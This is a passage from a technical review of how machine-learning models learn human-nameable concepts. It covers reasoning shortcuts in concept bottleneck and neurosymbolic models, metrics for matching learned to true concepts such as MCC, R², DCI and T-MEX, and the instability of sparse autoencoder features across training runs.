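The NeurIPS 2025 version repeats the preprint's results for these tasks and adds BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam images with four driving actions and 21 yes-or-no concepts. DeepProbLog scored 0.69 on labels and 0.44 on concepts, and the bottleneck scored 0.62 and 0.43. Neither model is close to a perfect fit, so their wrong concepts could come from a failure to learn the task rather than from reasoning shortcuts.

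Collapse on this dataset was 0.88 for DeepProbLog and 0.06 for the bottleneck, even though their concept scores are almost equal. The appendix defines m, the number of possible concept combinations, in two ways. One formula sets it to 2ᵏ for k yes-or-no concepts, or about 2.1 million here. With about 4,500 test images, an extractor could output at most about 4,500 of these combinations, so its collapse would be above 0.99. The published values fit the other definition, which counts only combinations that occur in the annotations or the predictions. Under that definition, an extractor that outputs a new, wrong combination for nearly every image also gets a low collapse, so the bottleneck's 0.06 is weak evidence that it kept the true concepts apart.

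### Digit pairs in an unseen order

Learning the wrong concepts causes errors when new data differ from the training data. Bortolotti and colleagues tested this with the version of the parity task that leaves out pairs with an even digit on the left and an odd one on the right. They trained the concept bottleneck on that version and tested it on the missing pairs. In some runs they also annotated the digits or supervised the inference layer by feeding it true digits and training it to output the right parity.

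| Digits annotated | Inference layer supervised | Label score, familiar orders | Label score, unseen order | Layer score, unseen order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| no | yes | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| yes | no | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| yes | yes | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Every pair in the unseen order has an odd sum, so a label score of 0.01 means that the model classified almost all of these sums as even. This is far worse than random guessing, which would score about 0.5.

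Annotating all the digits raised the score to only 0.40, since even perfect concepts leave the inference layer undetermined for the missing pairs.

The second row is harder to explain. Under the true parity rule, any extractor that fits the familiar pairs also gives the right parity for the unseen order, no matter how many digits share a symbol. The score of 0.01 therefore implies that the supervised layer was still wrong for the unseen order, at least for the symbols in use. The paper doesn't make clear whether the supervision included those combinations.

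The last row is also puzzling. If the extractor reads nearly every digit correctly, the label score and the layer score should be about the same, but they are 0.97 and 0.69. The layer score has a standard deviation of 0.27, so it varied widely between runs. Supervising both parts produced the right labels in this test, but the layer score doesn't show that the layer learned the right rule for every combination.

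### Annotating concepts

In rsbench, Bortolotti and colleagues describe concept annotations as the only general and certain way to avoid shortcuts, but say they are rarely available. If every digit has annotations and the extractor fits them, its concept map must be the identity. The limited experimental evidence is consistent with this. On both the parity task and Clevr, more annotation improved the concepts and the inference layer and reduced collapse.

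Annotating only a few concept values can help very little. On the parity task with missing pairs, Bortolotti and colleagues also trained a bottleneck with a fifth of the concepts annotated. Its concept score was 0.07 and its collapse 0.80, as if it had no annotations. The preprint gives two digits as an example of such a fifth, and in the experiments on remedies the first two annotated digits were 3 and 4. If the same two digits were annotated here, an extractor could output "3" for every odd digit and "4" for every even one and still agree with all the annotations and parity labels, which would explain the result.

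Such annotations reduce the possibilities only slowly. With a fixed parity rule, annotating the 3s and 4s leaves five choices for each of the other eight digits, so 5⁸ = 390,625 of the 19,531,250 permitted maps remain. Annotating eight digits still leaves 25 maps.

The same small number of labels would help more if it included one example of each digit. The extractor that outputs only "3" and "4" would then get eight of the ten labels wrong. But a flexible network could memorize the ten labelled images and still merge the digits in all the others. A prototype classifier makes this harder. It converts every image into a list of numbers and assigns each new image to the digit whose labelled example, or prototype, is nearest. To merge 4s with 8s, the network would have to place most 4s closer to the labelled 8 than to the labelled 4, although 4s look more like each other than like 8s.

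The advantage of prototypes depends on how easily the network can place images of the same concept close together. This is plausibly easy for digits, but less so for a concept such as "pedestrian" in a dashcam image, where most of the pixels show something else. A single example can also be unusual, such as a 4 that looks like a 9. Bortolotti and colleagues did not include prototypes in their comparison.

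### Several tasks with the same concepts

Training one extractor on several tasks also constrains the concepts. If the rules are known, a model that fits all the tasks perfectly also fits the single task that combines their rules, and fewer concept maps satisfy the combined rule.

The rule that the car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian permits 27 concept maps. If every image also comes with the right decision for an ambulance in an emergency, which must stop only for pedestrians, the labels distinguish three situations: an empty road, a red light without a pedestrian, and any situation with a pedestrian. Only the last covers two combinations of concepts, "pedestrian only" and "both", and each can map to either. This leaves 2 × 2 = 4 maps. All four get the pedestrian variable right and can be wrong only about red lights when a pedestrian is present.

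A further task could remove this doubt, but only if its label depends on the red light even when a pedestrian is present. Such tasks may be hard to find, and in the extreme case the extra label is just an annotation of the red light.

More tasks help less if the inference layer is learned. Bortolotti and colleagues show that even with enough tasks to distinguish every combination of concepts, the extractor can be any invertible map on those combinations. More tasks can therefore prevent merging, but the learned concepts may still be entangled. The published experiments contain no results for this remedy.

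### Processing objects separately

Reading each digit separately rules out entanglement between the two digits and requires no annotations. Bortolotti and colleagues did this for every model on the digit tasks and Clevr, so their results show which problems remain with this method but don't measure how much it helps.

Cropping works only if the concepts belong to different parts of the input. In Clevr, cropping an object separates it from its neighbours, but its colour and shape are still in the same crop. In the rsbench task Kand-Logic, the images contain coloured geometric figures, and a rule concerns how many figures share a colour or a shape. Bortolotti and colleagues note that a model can confuse colour with shape when either is enough to give the right label, and no crop can prevent that.

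### Penalties that need no labels

Three other remedies add a penalty to the training objective and use no extra labels. Bortolotti and colleagues tested them on the bottleneck with the parity task, separately and together, and kept only runs that fitted the labels as well as possible. The table compares them with the two kinds of supervision.

| Remedy | What it should prevent | Effect on concept and layer scores | Effect on collapse |
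|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated concepts | All wrong concept maps | Improved with more annotation | Improved with more annotation |
| Supervised inference layer | A wrong rule | No clear benefit | No clear benefit |
| Reconstruction | Merging | No benefit | No clear benefit |
| Entropy | Unused symbols | No benefit | No clear benefit |
| Contrastive learning | Different images with the same concepts | No benefit | Improved |
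| All three penalties together | Merging and unused symbols | No benefit | Improved |

A reconstruction penalty requires a second network, the decoder, to redraw the image from the learned concepts. If the extractor outputs the same symbol for a 4 and an 8, the decoder cannot redraw both correctly. If the extractor processes digits separately and merges none of them, every remaining concept map on the parity task is a relabelling of the digits, so matching would work.

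But a digit alone does not determine its handwriting, so the extractor also passes some style variables to the decoder. If these variables record whether the image shows a 4 or an 8, the decoder can draw it correctly even though the concept encodes only "even", which defeats the purpose of the penalty. The proof that reconstruction prevents merging therefore assumes that the network handles concepts and style independently. A network that can store the digit in either the concepts or the style variables may not satisfy this assumption, which would explain why the penalty did not help.

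The entropy penalty increases as the extractor uses its symbols less evenly over many images. It is 0 when all ten symbols are equally common and 1 − log 2/log 10, or about 0.70, when the extractor uses only two, equally often, so it clearly discourages reducing digits to their parity.

An extractor can avoid the penalty without learning the digits. Suppose it divides images of even digits into five equal groups by handwriting slant and does the same for odd digits. All ten symbols are then equally common, the collapse is 0, and every parity label can still be right. But if slant is unrelated to the digit, each symbol covers five digits equally, so the accuracy after matching is still 20 percent.

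This also explains why the same kind of penalty can help on one task and be useless on another. On the sum task, the small entropy term raised the bottleneck's concept score from 0.74 to 0.99, because the labels distinguish all ten digits. On the parity task, the score was 0.09 with the term and 0.08 without it. The parity labels don't distinguish digits of the same parity, and using more symbols doesn't supply that information.

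Contrastive learning pairs each image with an altered copy, such as a cropped or blurred version, and trains the network to give the two similar concepts and other images different ones. If a batch of 128 images uses two equally common symbols, about 64 images share each symbol, so the concepts do little to distinguish an image's copy from the other images. With ten symbols, only about 13 images share each one. The contrastive penalty therefore favours using more symbols, and it was the only one of the three to reduce merging consistently.

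Yet the concept score did not improve. One possible reason is that a network could learn groups that are stable under small crops or blurs but don't correspond to digits. In the slant example, such changes barely affect a digit's slant. The paper does not report which features separated the symbols. Of the three penalties, the researchers tested only contrastive learning on Clevr, because it had done best, and found a similar pattern.

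Each of these tests trained small networks on simple images and used a single penalty strength, chosen by a search, so better versions may exist. However, any method that uses only images and parity labels must separate the even digits from each other by visual similarity. This works only if the groups the network separates most easily are the ones people have names for.

### Reporting doubt about concepts

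If the labels permit several meanings, a model's predictions can reflect that uncertainty instead of favoring one meaning. BEARS, which Marconato, Bortolotti and others introduced in 2024, does this with an ensemble. It trains several extractors one after another for the same rule and encourages them to differ. When they disagree about an image, their average prediction is uncertain.

In the MNIST-Half task, for example, the three permitted maps agree on 0 and 1, but each assigns a different symbol (2, 3 or 4) to the digit 2. If an ensemble contains one extractor for each map, its average gives a single symbol a probability of 1 when the digit is 0 or 1, and gives three symbols a probability of one third each when the digit is 2. A user would learn that the readings of 0 and 1 are reliable and that the training data do not determine the symbol for 2.

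An ensemble can only reveal alternative concept assignments that its members have learned. If all its members label every pedestrian as a red light, their averaged prediction will look certain even though it is wrong.

BEARS assumes the rule is given, so Bortolotti and colleagues had to adapt it for models that learn the rule. Their version trains one extractor together with an inference layer, freezes the layer, and then trains the other extractors to work with it. The ensemble's members can therefore learn different concepts, but they all share the first model's rule. If the first model learns to subtract parities, every other member has to use subtraction too.

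This version scored 0.30 on concepts in the parity task, compared with 0.07 for the probabilistic variant it is based on. But on the sum task it scored 0.76 on labels and 0.87 on concepts, while the single model scored 0.91 and 0.92. Bortolotti and colleagues say the loss occurs because the method deliberately gives up some accuracy to improve calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the model is right. The published tables don't report calibration for the concepts, so they don't show whether the ensemble was uncertain about the right digits.

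Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. It uses annotated examples to make the sets large enough to contain the true value with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. Suppose we apply it to an extractor that reduces digits to their parity, and use annotations to estimate how likely each digit is for each symbol. Four even digits would cover only 80 percent of the images with the "even" symbol, so the set has to include all five. If only 4 and 7 share a symbol, that symbol's set needs both digits, and each of the other eight symbols needs only one. The sets show which digits share a symbol, without giving that symbol a single wrong label.

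The usual coverage guarantee is an average over all images, which is not enough for rare concepts. In the driving example, a model that always returns "no pedestrian" meets a 90 percent guarantee while missing every pedestrian. To prevent this, we can require 90 percent coverage separately for images with and without a pedestrian. An extractor whose "red light" variable also turns on for pedestrians would then have to include "pedestrian" among the possible answers for most images where the variable is on, including many that show only a red light.

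## Why a high matching score can mislead

The scores for the digit tasks treated digits as categories, so an extractor could consistently swap two symbols without lowering its score. Research on continuous latent variables mostly uses other scores. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 conference papers on nonlinear independent component analysis and on recovering causally related variables. Of these, 25 used the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), nine used R² and two used a score called DCI. None of these three scores tests exactly the condition that naming requires.

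### Three scores and what they test

For k true concepts and as many learned ones, the MCC is

MCC = (1/k) max_π Σᵢ |corr(Gᵢ, C_π(i))|,

where the maximum is over all one-to-one assignments π. The usual (Pearson) correlation is 1 or −1 only if the two variables lie on a straight line, so an MCC of 1 means recovery up to permutation, scaling and shifts. A variant uses Spearman correlation, which replaces values with their ranks. It reaches 1 for any recoding that preserves or reverses the order, so it tests for element-wise invertible maps of continuous concepts.

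R² from a linear probe tests whether the learned variables recover the true concepts up to an affine map. The probe predicts each concept as a weighted sum of all the learned variables plus a constant. R² is the share of a concept's variance that this prediction explains, averaged over the concepts.

The DCI disentanglement score, which Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams introduced in 2018, also trains a probe, often one that can fit curves. It records how important each learned variable is for predicting each true concept, then divides a variable's importances by their sum to get shares p. The variable's score is

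D = 1 − H(p)/log k,

where H is the entropy of the shares. With two concepts, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.53, and equal shares give 0. The overall score is an average in which more important variables count more. It is aimed at the element-wise class, but it also allows several learned variables to represent one concept.

The table compares the scores for two independent concepts, which are standard normal in the first three rows. The DCI column assumes an ideal probe that can fit any curve.

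| Learned variables | MCC (Pearson) | MCC (Spearman) | Linear R² | DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cubes | 0.77 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 0.69 | 1 | 0 |
| Values 0, 1, 2, 3 recoded as 1, 3, 0, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Linear R² is higher for the rotation than for the cubes, even though only the cubes have correct names. The appendix of *ICE-BeeM* describes the MCC as unaffected by transformations of individual components, but with Pearson correlation this is true only if the transformations are linear. It gives the example of two independent variables that have been swapped and squared. If the variables are symmetric around 0, each has a correlation of 0 with its own square, so the MCC is 0.

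### A perfect copy with a score of zero

The last row of the table is the most serious error for discrete concepts. Suppose a concept takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and the extractor outputs 1, 3, 0 and 2 for them. Both variables have a mean of 1.5. Their deviations from the mean are

−1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 for the concept and −0.5, 1.5, −1.5, 0.5 for the learned values.

The products of these deviations are 0.75, −0.75, −0.75 and 0.75, which sum to 0, so the correlation is 0 even though each learned value corresponds to exactly one true value. Spearman correlation is also 0, because ranking the values doesn't change their spacing. Yes-or-no concepts don't have this problem, since swapping 0 and 1 only changes the sign of the correlation.

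Mutual information measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about G:

I(C; G) = H(G) − H(G | C).

Here H(G) is 2 bits and H(G | C) is 0, so C contains both bits. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives mutual information as an example of a quantity that stays the same under invertible recoding. Dividing the mutual information by H(G) puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

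Estimates of mutual information from small samples are too high on average. For two unrelated ten-valued variables and 500 examples, the excess is about 0.12 bits. A high value also doesn't rule out entanglement, because a learned concept with a separate symbol for every pair of digits has full mutual information with each digit.

Another solution is to match one-hot values. This replaces the concept G with four yes-or-no variables, "G is 0", "G is 1" and so on, and does the same for the learned concept C. "G is 0" then has a correlation of 1 with "C is 1", and each of the other three values of G has a correlation of 1 with a different value of C. Matching the values in a confusion matrix gives the same pairs.

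### Correlated concepts

To study false positives, Joshi and colleagues constructed encoders instead of training them. They drew true factors from a chosen distribution and computed the "learned" variables with a formula, such as multiplying by a matrix. Because nothing was trained, any misleading score comes from how the score is calculated. Most of their tests used five factors, 1,000 samples and five random seeds. The study excludes discrete factors and stochastic encoders, which can give different outputs for the same input, so its results don't apply directly to digits or to extractors that sample their concepts.

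One of their calculations can be applied to a merged concept. Suppose G₁ and G₂ are standard normal with correlation ρ, and both learned variables equal G₁ + G₂. Nobody can recover either concept from the sum. But the sum has a correlation with each of them of

√((1 + ρ)/2).

The MCC is therefore 0.22 if ρ is −0.9, 0.71 if ρ is 0, and 0.97 if ρ is 0.9. The extractor is the same in all three cases, and only the data differ. Linear R² is also misleading here, since it equals (1 + ρ)/2, or 0.95 when ρ is 0.9.

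Joshi and colleagues also analyse mixtures that lose no information, such as C₁ = G₁ + ½G₂ and C₂ = ½G₁ + G₂. The MCC is 0.89 when the concepts are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9. It approaches 1 as the correlation approaches 1 or −1, even though both learned variables are still mixtures. Yao and colleagues claim that the MCC equals 1 for such linear mixtures, but the formula gives exactly 1 only in these limits.

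When a linear probe can undo a mixture, R² is 1 however correlated the factors are. Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated factors, which suits a theorem that guarantees recovery up to affine maps, but not the naming of individual concepts. In their tests, the DCI score distinguished mixtures from separate copies, but it fell close to 0 even for moderate mixing, so a low score could mean that the information is either mixed or missing.

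### Missing and extra variables

When there are fewer learned variables than true concepts, the MCC usually averages over only the matched pairs. In one test, an encoder copied some of ten independent factors and dropped the rest. The MCC stayed at 1.0 even when the encoder kept only one factor, while R² fell roughly in proportion to the number kept. We can correct the MCC by dividing the sum of the matched correlations by the number of true concepts, which gives every missing concept a score of 0. An encoder that keeps three of the ten factors then scores 0.3.

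This correction is too harsh if the missing concept is redundant. When one factor was the cube of another, dropping it left R² near 1, since the probe could predict it from the remaining one. But R² fell when the dropped factor was a function of two others, as voltage is the product of current and resistance, even though no information had been lost.

The paper is inconsistent about how DCI treats dropped factors. According to a proof in the appendix, the score approaches 1 because factors with no importance are left out of the average. But according to the description of the experiment, the score declined steadily as more factors were dropped.

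Learning more variables than there are factors can make a matching score too low or too high. An encoder can represent an angle by its sine and cosine, which together determine the angle but individually do not. The MCC for such a code fell from about 0.85 with two variables per factor to about 0.65 with ten, although every factor remained recoverable. For linear mixtures, the DCI score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 learned variables per factor to 0.80 with ten, although the variables were still mixtures of factors.

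### How noise gets a high score

Matching selects the highest correlations, so it also selects those that are high by chance. Suppose the learned variables are pure noise and we have n annotated samples. Each correlation is then approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. The chance that a normal variable exceeds t standard deviations shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/2). Among m candidates, we expect about one above t when m e^(−t²/2) = 1, which gives t = √(2 log m). The best of m chance correlations is therefore about

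√(2 log m / n),

where log is the natural logarithm. If there are many more learned variables than true concepts, the concepts rarely compete for the same partner, so the MCC is close to this value. With 100 samples, it is 0.21 for ten learned variables and 0.37 for a thousand. Adding variables raises it slowly, while four times as many samples halve it.

Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise in simulations with half as many learned dimensions as samples and as many learned variables as true ones. Their formula gives 0.48 for this case, calculated for ten dimensions and 20 samples. They attribute the difference to the formula being loose for small m and to chance correlations having heavier tails than a normal distribution when n is small.

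A small sample certainly raises the score, but an average of 0.83 is probably too high for 20 samples. With that many, the best of ten chance correlations averages about 0.43 under the exact distribution, and requiring a one-to-one assignment can only lower the result. An average of 0.83 would be expected with about four samples. The researchers held out a fifth of the data for the scores that need a trained probe, so they may also have computed the MCC on that fifth, which would be four samples.

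They also advise against relying on the MCC when the number of learned dimensions is more than a tenth of the number of samples. This ratio is a crude guide, because the formula can give different values for the same ratio. It gives 0.48 for 10 dimensions and 20 samples, but 0.08 for 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 samples.

### Separating a leak from a correlation

A learned concept that matches one true concept can also predict a second, either because it contains information about the second that it shouldn't or because the two true concepts are correlated. Yao and colleagues illustrate the latter case with G₂ = aG₁ + e, where e is independent noise. A perfect copy of G₁ predicts G₂ with an R² of a²V(G₁)/(a²V(G₁) + V(e)), where V is the variance. If a and V(G₁) are 1 and V(e) is 0.1, the R² is 0.91, even though the copy contains no information about G₂ beyond what G₁ contains.

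Their alternative, T-MEX, tests whether a learned variable still depends on a true concept when all the other true concepts are held fixed. It counts how many of the results differ from the expected pattern. In a simulation, one learned variable was supposed to represent only G₁, the first of three related latent variables. The table gives averages over 50 datasets of 4,096 observations each.

| Learned variable | R² for G₁ | R² for G₂ | R² for G₃ | T-MEX |
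|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Insufficiently trained | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.18 |
| Well trained, then mixed with G₂ and G₃ | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 2.00 |

Mixing in the other two variables lowered the R² for both of them, so R² makes the mixed variable look more specific to G₁ than the well-trained one. T-MEX detected both unwanted dependencies in every dataset. Its score of 0.12 for the well-trained variable is close to the 0.1 false alarms we expect from two tests at the 5 percent level.

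T-MEX can still miss a leak if there are too few samples, and with many samples it counts tiny leaks the same as large ones. It also can't test a concept that the others completely determine, because that concept can't vary while the others stay fixed.

An earlier method compares the learned concepts with the labels themselves. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, train a small network to predict each true concept from each learned concept alone. They measure success by the probability that the network ranks an example with the concept above one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. This gives a full table of scores, the purity matrix. They compute a second table with the true labels in place of the learned concepts, which shows how well the concepts predict each other anyway. The oracle impurity score is

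2‖π_learned − π_true‖/k,

where π_learned and π_true are the two tables and the bars mean the square root of the sum of squared differences. A score of 0 means that each learned concept predicts the true ones exactly as well as its own label does.

One test of the score used five correlated yes-or-no concepts. In the pure version, each learned value was a random number between 0 and 0.05 for "no" and between 0.95 and 1 for "yes". The impure version divided each of these ranges into 16 parts and used the choice of part to encode the other four concepts. Rounding a learned value gives the right answer for its own concept in both versions, but in the impure version, any single learned value is enough to recover all five concepts.

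The oracle impurity score was 4.7 percent for the pure version and 22.6 percent for the impure one. DCI barely changed, from 99.99 to 99.50 percent. The mutual information gap was 99.93 percent for both, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of estimating mutual information. They also define a niche impurity score to detect information spread over several learned concepts, and it rose from 66 to 72 percent.

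Such hidden information can affect a model's behaviour because the inference layer receives the unrounded values. In another experiment, two concept bottleneck models had similar accuracy, but one had unbounded concept values and higher impurity. Replacing randomly chosen concept values with correct ones improved the purer model's label predictions but worsened the other model's.

The researchers describe their scores as robust to correlated concepts because the ranking of methods stayed the same with and without correlations, but the scores can still fail to reveal a missing concept. Suppose two equally common yes-or-no concepts agree in 95 percent of examples, and an extractor outputs the first concept twice. The learned and true tables then differ by 0.05 in two of their four entries. The oracle impurity score is only 0.07 and the MCC is 0.95, even though the second concept is missing.

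### Checks on a matching score

The simplest check is to measure the score a random encoder would get. We can shuffle the annotations among the examples, keeping each example's annotations together, and repeat the whole matching procedure many times. If an extractor assigns symbols at random to 100 images of digits, choosing the best matching gives an accuracy of about 25 percent, instead of the 10 percent expected from a fixed matching. A real score of 30 percent on 100 images would therefore be weak evidence. The baseline must use the same number of learned variables, true concepts and samples as the real test.

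Scoring on held-out labels removes most of this advantage. Khemakhem and colleagues chose the matching on one half of their test images and computed the MCC on the other half. They compared representations from different training runs, so their scores measure consistency between runs, but the same split works with labels. The random digit extractor's accuracy then falls to about 10 percent. If the score uses correlations, their signs should also come from the first half. Taking absolute values on the second half instead gives even a single unrelated pair an average score of about 0.18 with 20 samples.

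Neither check detects entanglement caused by correlated concepts, because the held-out examples have the same correlations. Detecting it requires the full table of scores, not only the matched pairs. If two concepts have a correlation of 0.9, a faithful copy of the first scores 1 for the first and 0.9 for the second, while a variable that is the sum of the two concepts scores 0.97 for both. The matched scores are almost the same, but the full tables differ. As with the purity scores, the table of the true concepts against each other shows what a correct extractor should produce. The full table also shows which concepts no learned variable predicts.

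The difference is easier to see if the concepts vary independently in the test data. The sum then scores 0.71 for both concepts, while the faithful copy scores 1 and 0. In the driving example, a test set with equal numbers of all four situations lowers the "red light" variable's accuracy from 93 to 75 percent, the same as its accuracy for pedestrians. If some combinations never occur in the existing data, someone has to collect or create them.

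It also helps to check the label predictions on the new data, because concept accuracy alone can miss a problem. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a model on images whose background colour matched the class 75 percent of the time. On images without this correlation, the model still predicted the concepts accurately but predicted the labels poorly, even though the concepts fully determined them. Its impurity scores were higher than those of a model trained without the coloured backgrounds, which suggests that its concept values also encoded the background.

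## Concepts found in the activations of trained networks

Unlike the models considered so far, language models and most other networks have no layer designed to hold concepts. As a language model processes a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, and training doesn't tie any of these numbers to a concept that people would name. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because it can be large in many unrelated contexts. Researchers therefore train a second model on these activations and look for concepts among the second model's variables, which they call features.

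For the second model, the activation vectors are the data, and the concepts that the language model represents are the latent variables. Many sets of latent variables could produce the same activations, so recovering the right ones again takes extra assumptions. The most common one is the linear representation hypothesis, which states that an activation vector h is a weighted sum of fixed directions,

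h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M,

where aᵢ is the direction for concept i and zᵢ is the strength of that concept in the text. A vector with a few thousand entries may have to represent far more concepts than that, so the equation has many solutions. But if each text involves only a few concepts, there may be just one solution in which most strengths are 0.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the directions and the strengths together. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write it as

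f = σ(Wh + b) and ĥ = Df + b′.

The encoder, on the left, multiplies the activation vector by a matrix W with one row per feature and adds b, which gives every feature a score. The function σ then sets most scores to 0. One common choice, ReLU, does this to all negative scores, and another, TopK, to all but the k largest. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each remaining value by that feature's direction, which is a column of D, and adds up the results and b′. The columns of D together form the dictionary. Training reduces

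‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

where the first term penalizes reconstruction error and the second penalizes active features. TopK versions can omit the second term, because k already limits how many features are active. The largest SAE that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has 98,304 features, and about 44 of them are active at a time.

In a small example, the activation vector is (1, 1) and three features have the directions (1, 0) for "blue", (0, 1) for "square" and (0.71, 0.71) for "blue square". If the rows of W equal these directions and b and b′ are 0, the scores are 1, 1 and 1.41. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the last score, and the decoder returns 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1), without error.

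The order of the features is arbitrary. If we rearrange the rows of W, the entries of b and the columns of D in the same way, the SAE computes the same output. ReLU also lets us rescale each feature without changing the output. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that training normally prevents this rescaling by fixing the length of every column of D at 1. Two SAEs with the same features should therefore differ only in the order of those features, and Hungarian matching can find the correspondence by comparing directions instead of annotations.

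The example also shows how sparsity can favour the wrong features. The values (1, 1, 0) reconstruct the vector as well as (0, 0, 1.41), but they use two active features instead of one and have a larger sum. Leask and colleagues describe the same effect for objects with three colours and three shapes. An SAE can learn six features for the individual colours and shapes, with two active for each object, or nine features for combinations such as "blue square", with only one active. A large dictionary has room for all nine, and using them lowers the sparsity penalty, although each one depends on two concepts.

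### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The SAEs trained on the same 8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose matched features between the SAEs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this once with the encoder rows and once with the decoder columns, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings paired it with the same feature at a similarity of at least 0.7.

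The SAEs shared only 42 percent of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the proportion of unmatched features. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

The threshold of 0.7 is far above chance, since two random directions in a space with 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04. But it is lenient for deciding whether two features represent the same concept. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and "blue square" has a similarity of 0.71 with "blue". These two could count as one shared feature if their encoder rows were equally close.

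Some features without a counterpart in the other SAE had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its nearest match in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Someone who studied only the other SAE would probably have missed this feature.

Agreement between runs fell as the number of features grew and rose with longer training. SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK versions. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had reported that over 90 percent of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to a training objective with many local optima. If they are right, the runs differ because training doesn't reach the best solution, which could still be unique.

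### Good reconstruction from different features

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues studied how much data an SAE needs. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table shows the results for the language model Gemma-2-2B. "Same partner" means matching by encoder and by decoder gave the same reference feature, and "shared" means both similarities also exceeded 0.7.

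| SAE type | Activation vectors | Same partner | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the number of active features over a whole batch instead of for each input. With 25 or 50 million vectors, the SAEs' reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as the reference, even though most features were not shared. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same features.

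Less training may explain part of the difference. The paper states that each vector is used once and that the number of training steps is the same for all budgets, but these can't both be true if the batch size is fixed. With batches of 2,048, 5 million vectors allow about 2,400 steps and 500 million allow about 244,000.

The numbers may also overstate the agreement between independent runs. In two of the paper's three examples of matched features, the two features have the same position in their dictionaries. With thousands of positions, this would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights.

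Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features of the two SAEs converge as data increase if both runs share an objective and have enough data to estimate it, training approaches the best solution, and that solution is unique up to the order of the features. More data can ensure only that the objective is estimated well.

### Larger and smaller dictionaries

If SAEs recovered a fixed list of concepts, a larger dictionary would contain the features of a smaller one plus new ones. Leask and colleagues tested this on eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature divides into simpler ones).

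One way to test whether an SAE is complete is to insert single features from a larger SAE into it. A feature that improves the reconstruction supplies information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that worsens it adds information the SAE already had, which is then counted twice. In the SAE with 1,536 features, 657 features, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart among the 768 features of the smallest SAE. Inserting features like these generally improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so it was incomplete.

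To test whether features are atomic, they trained another SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 features. It broke the direction for "Einstein" into parts that included science, famous people, German and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of the parts picked the original feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so the parts left much of each feature unexplained.

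Peng, Kleinberg and Garg reach a more favourable conclusion in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026). They assume that a true dictionary exists and predict that larger SAEs recover more of it, starting with the most common concepts. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70 percent of the features in SAEs of size 4,000 had a match in each of the five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their features, depending on the pair of collections. In some cases, a general feature disappeared as the SAE grew and returned in a still larger one.

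These results can be compatible with the low agreement between seeds if common concepts are easy to recover and rare ones are not. Paulo and Belrose's data only partly support this explanation. The most frequently active features tended to be shared by all nine SAEs, but many features without a counterpart were active more often than some shared ones.

### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

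Two SAEs can learn exactly the same features and both miss the underlying concepts. For example, if the sparsity penalty favours nine combinations of colour and shape, every run may learn those nine, and none will contain a feature for "blue". Nelson and colleagues distinguish statistical from structural identifiability, and comparing runs can test only the former.

Disagreement between SAEs is also ambiguous, because two runs could recover different parts of the true list of concepts without either being wrong. This could happen if a language model represents a million concepts and each SAE has room for 32,768. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that two SAEs which find different candidate mechanisms cannot both be correct. Their conclusion follows if each dictionary is supposed to list all the concepts.

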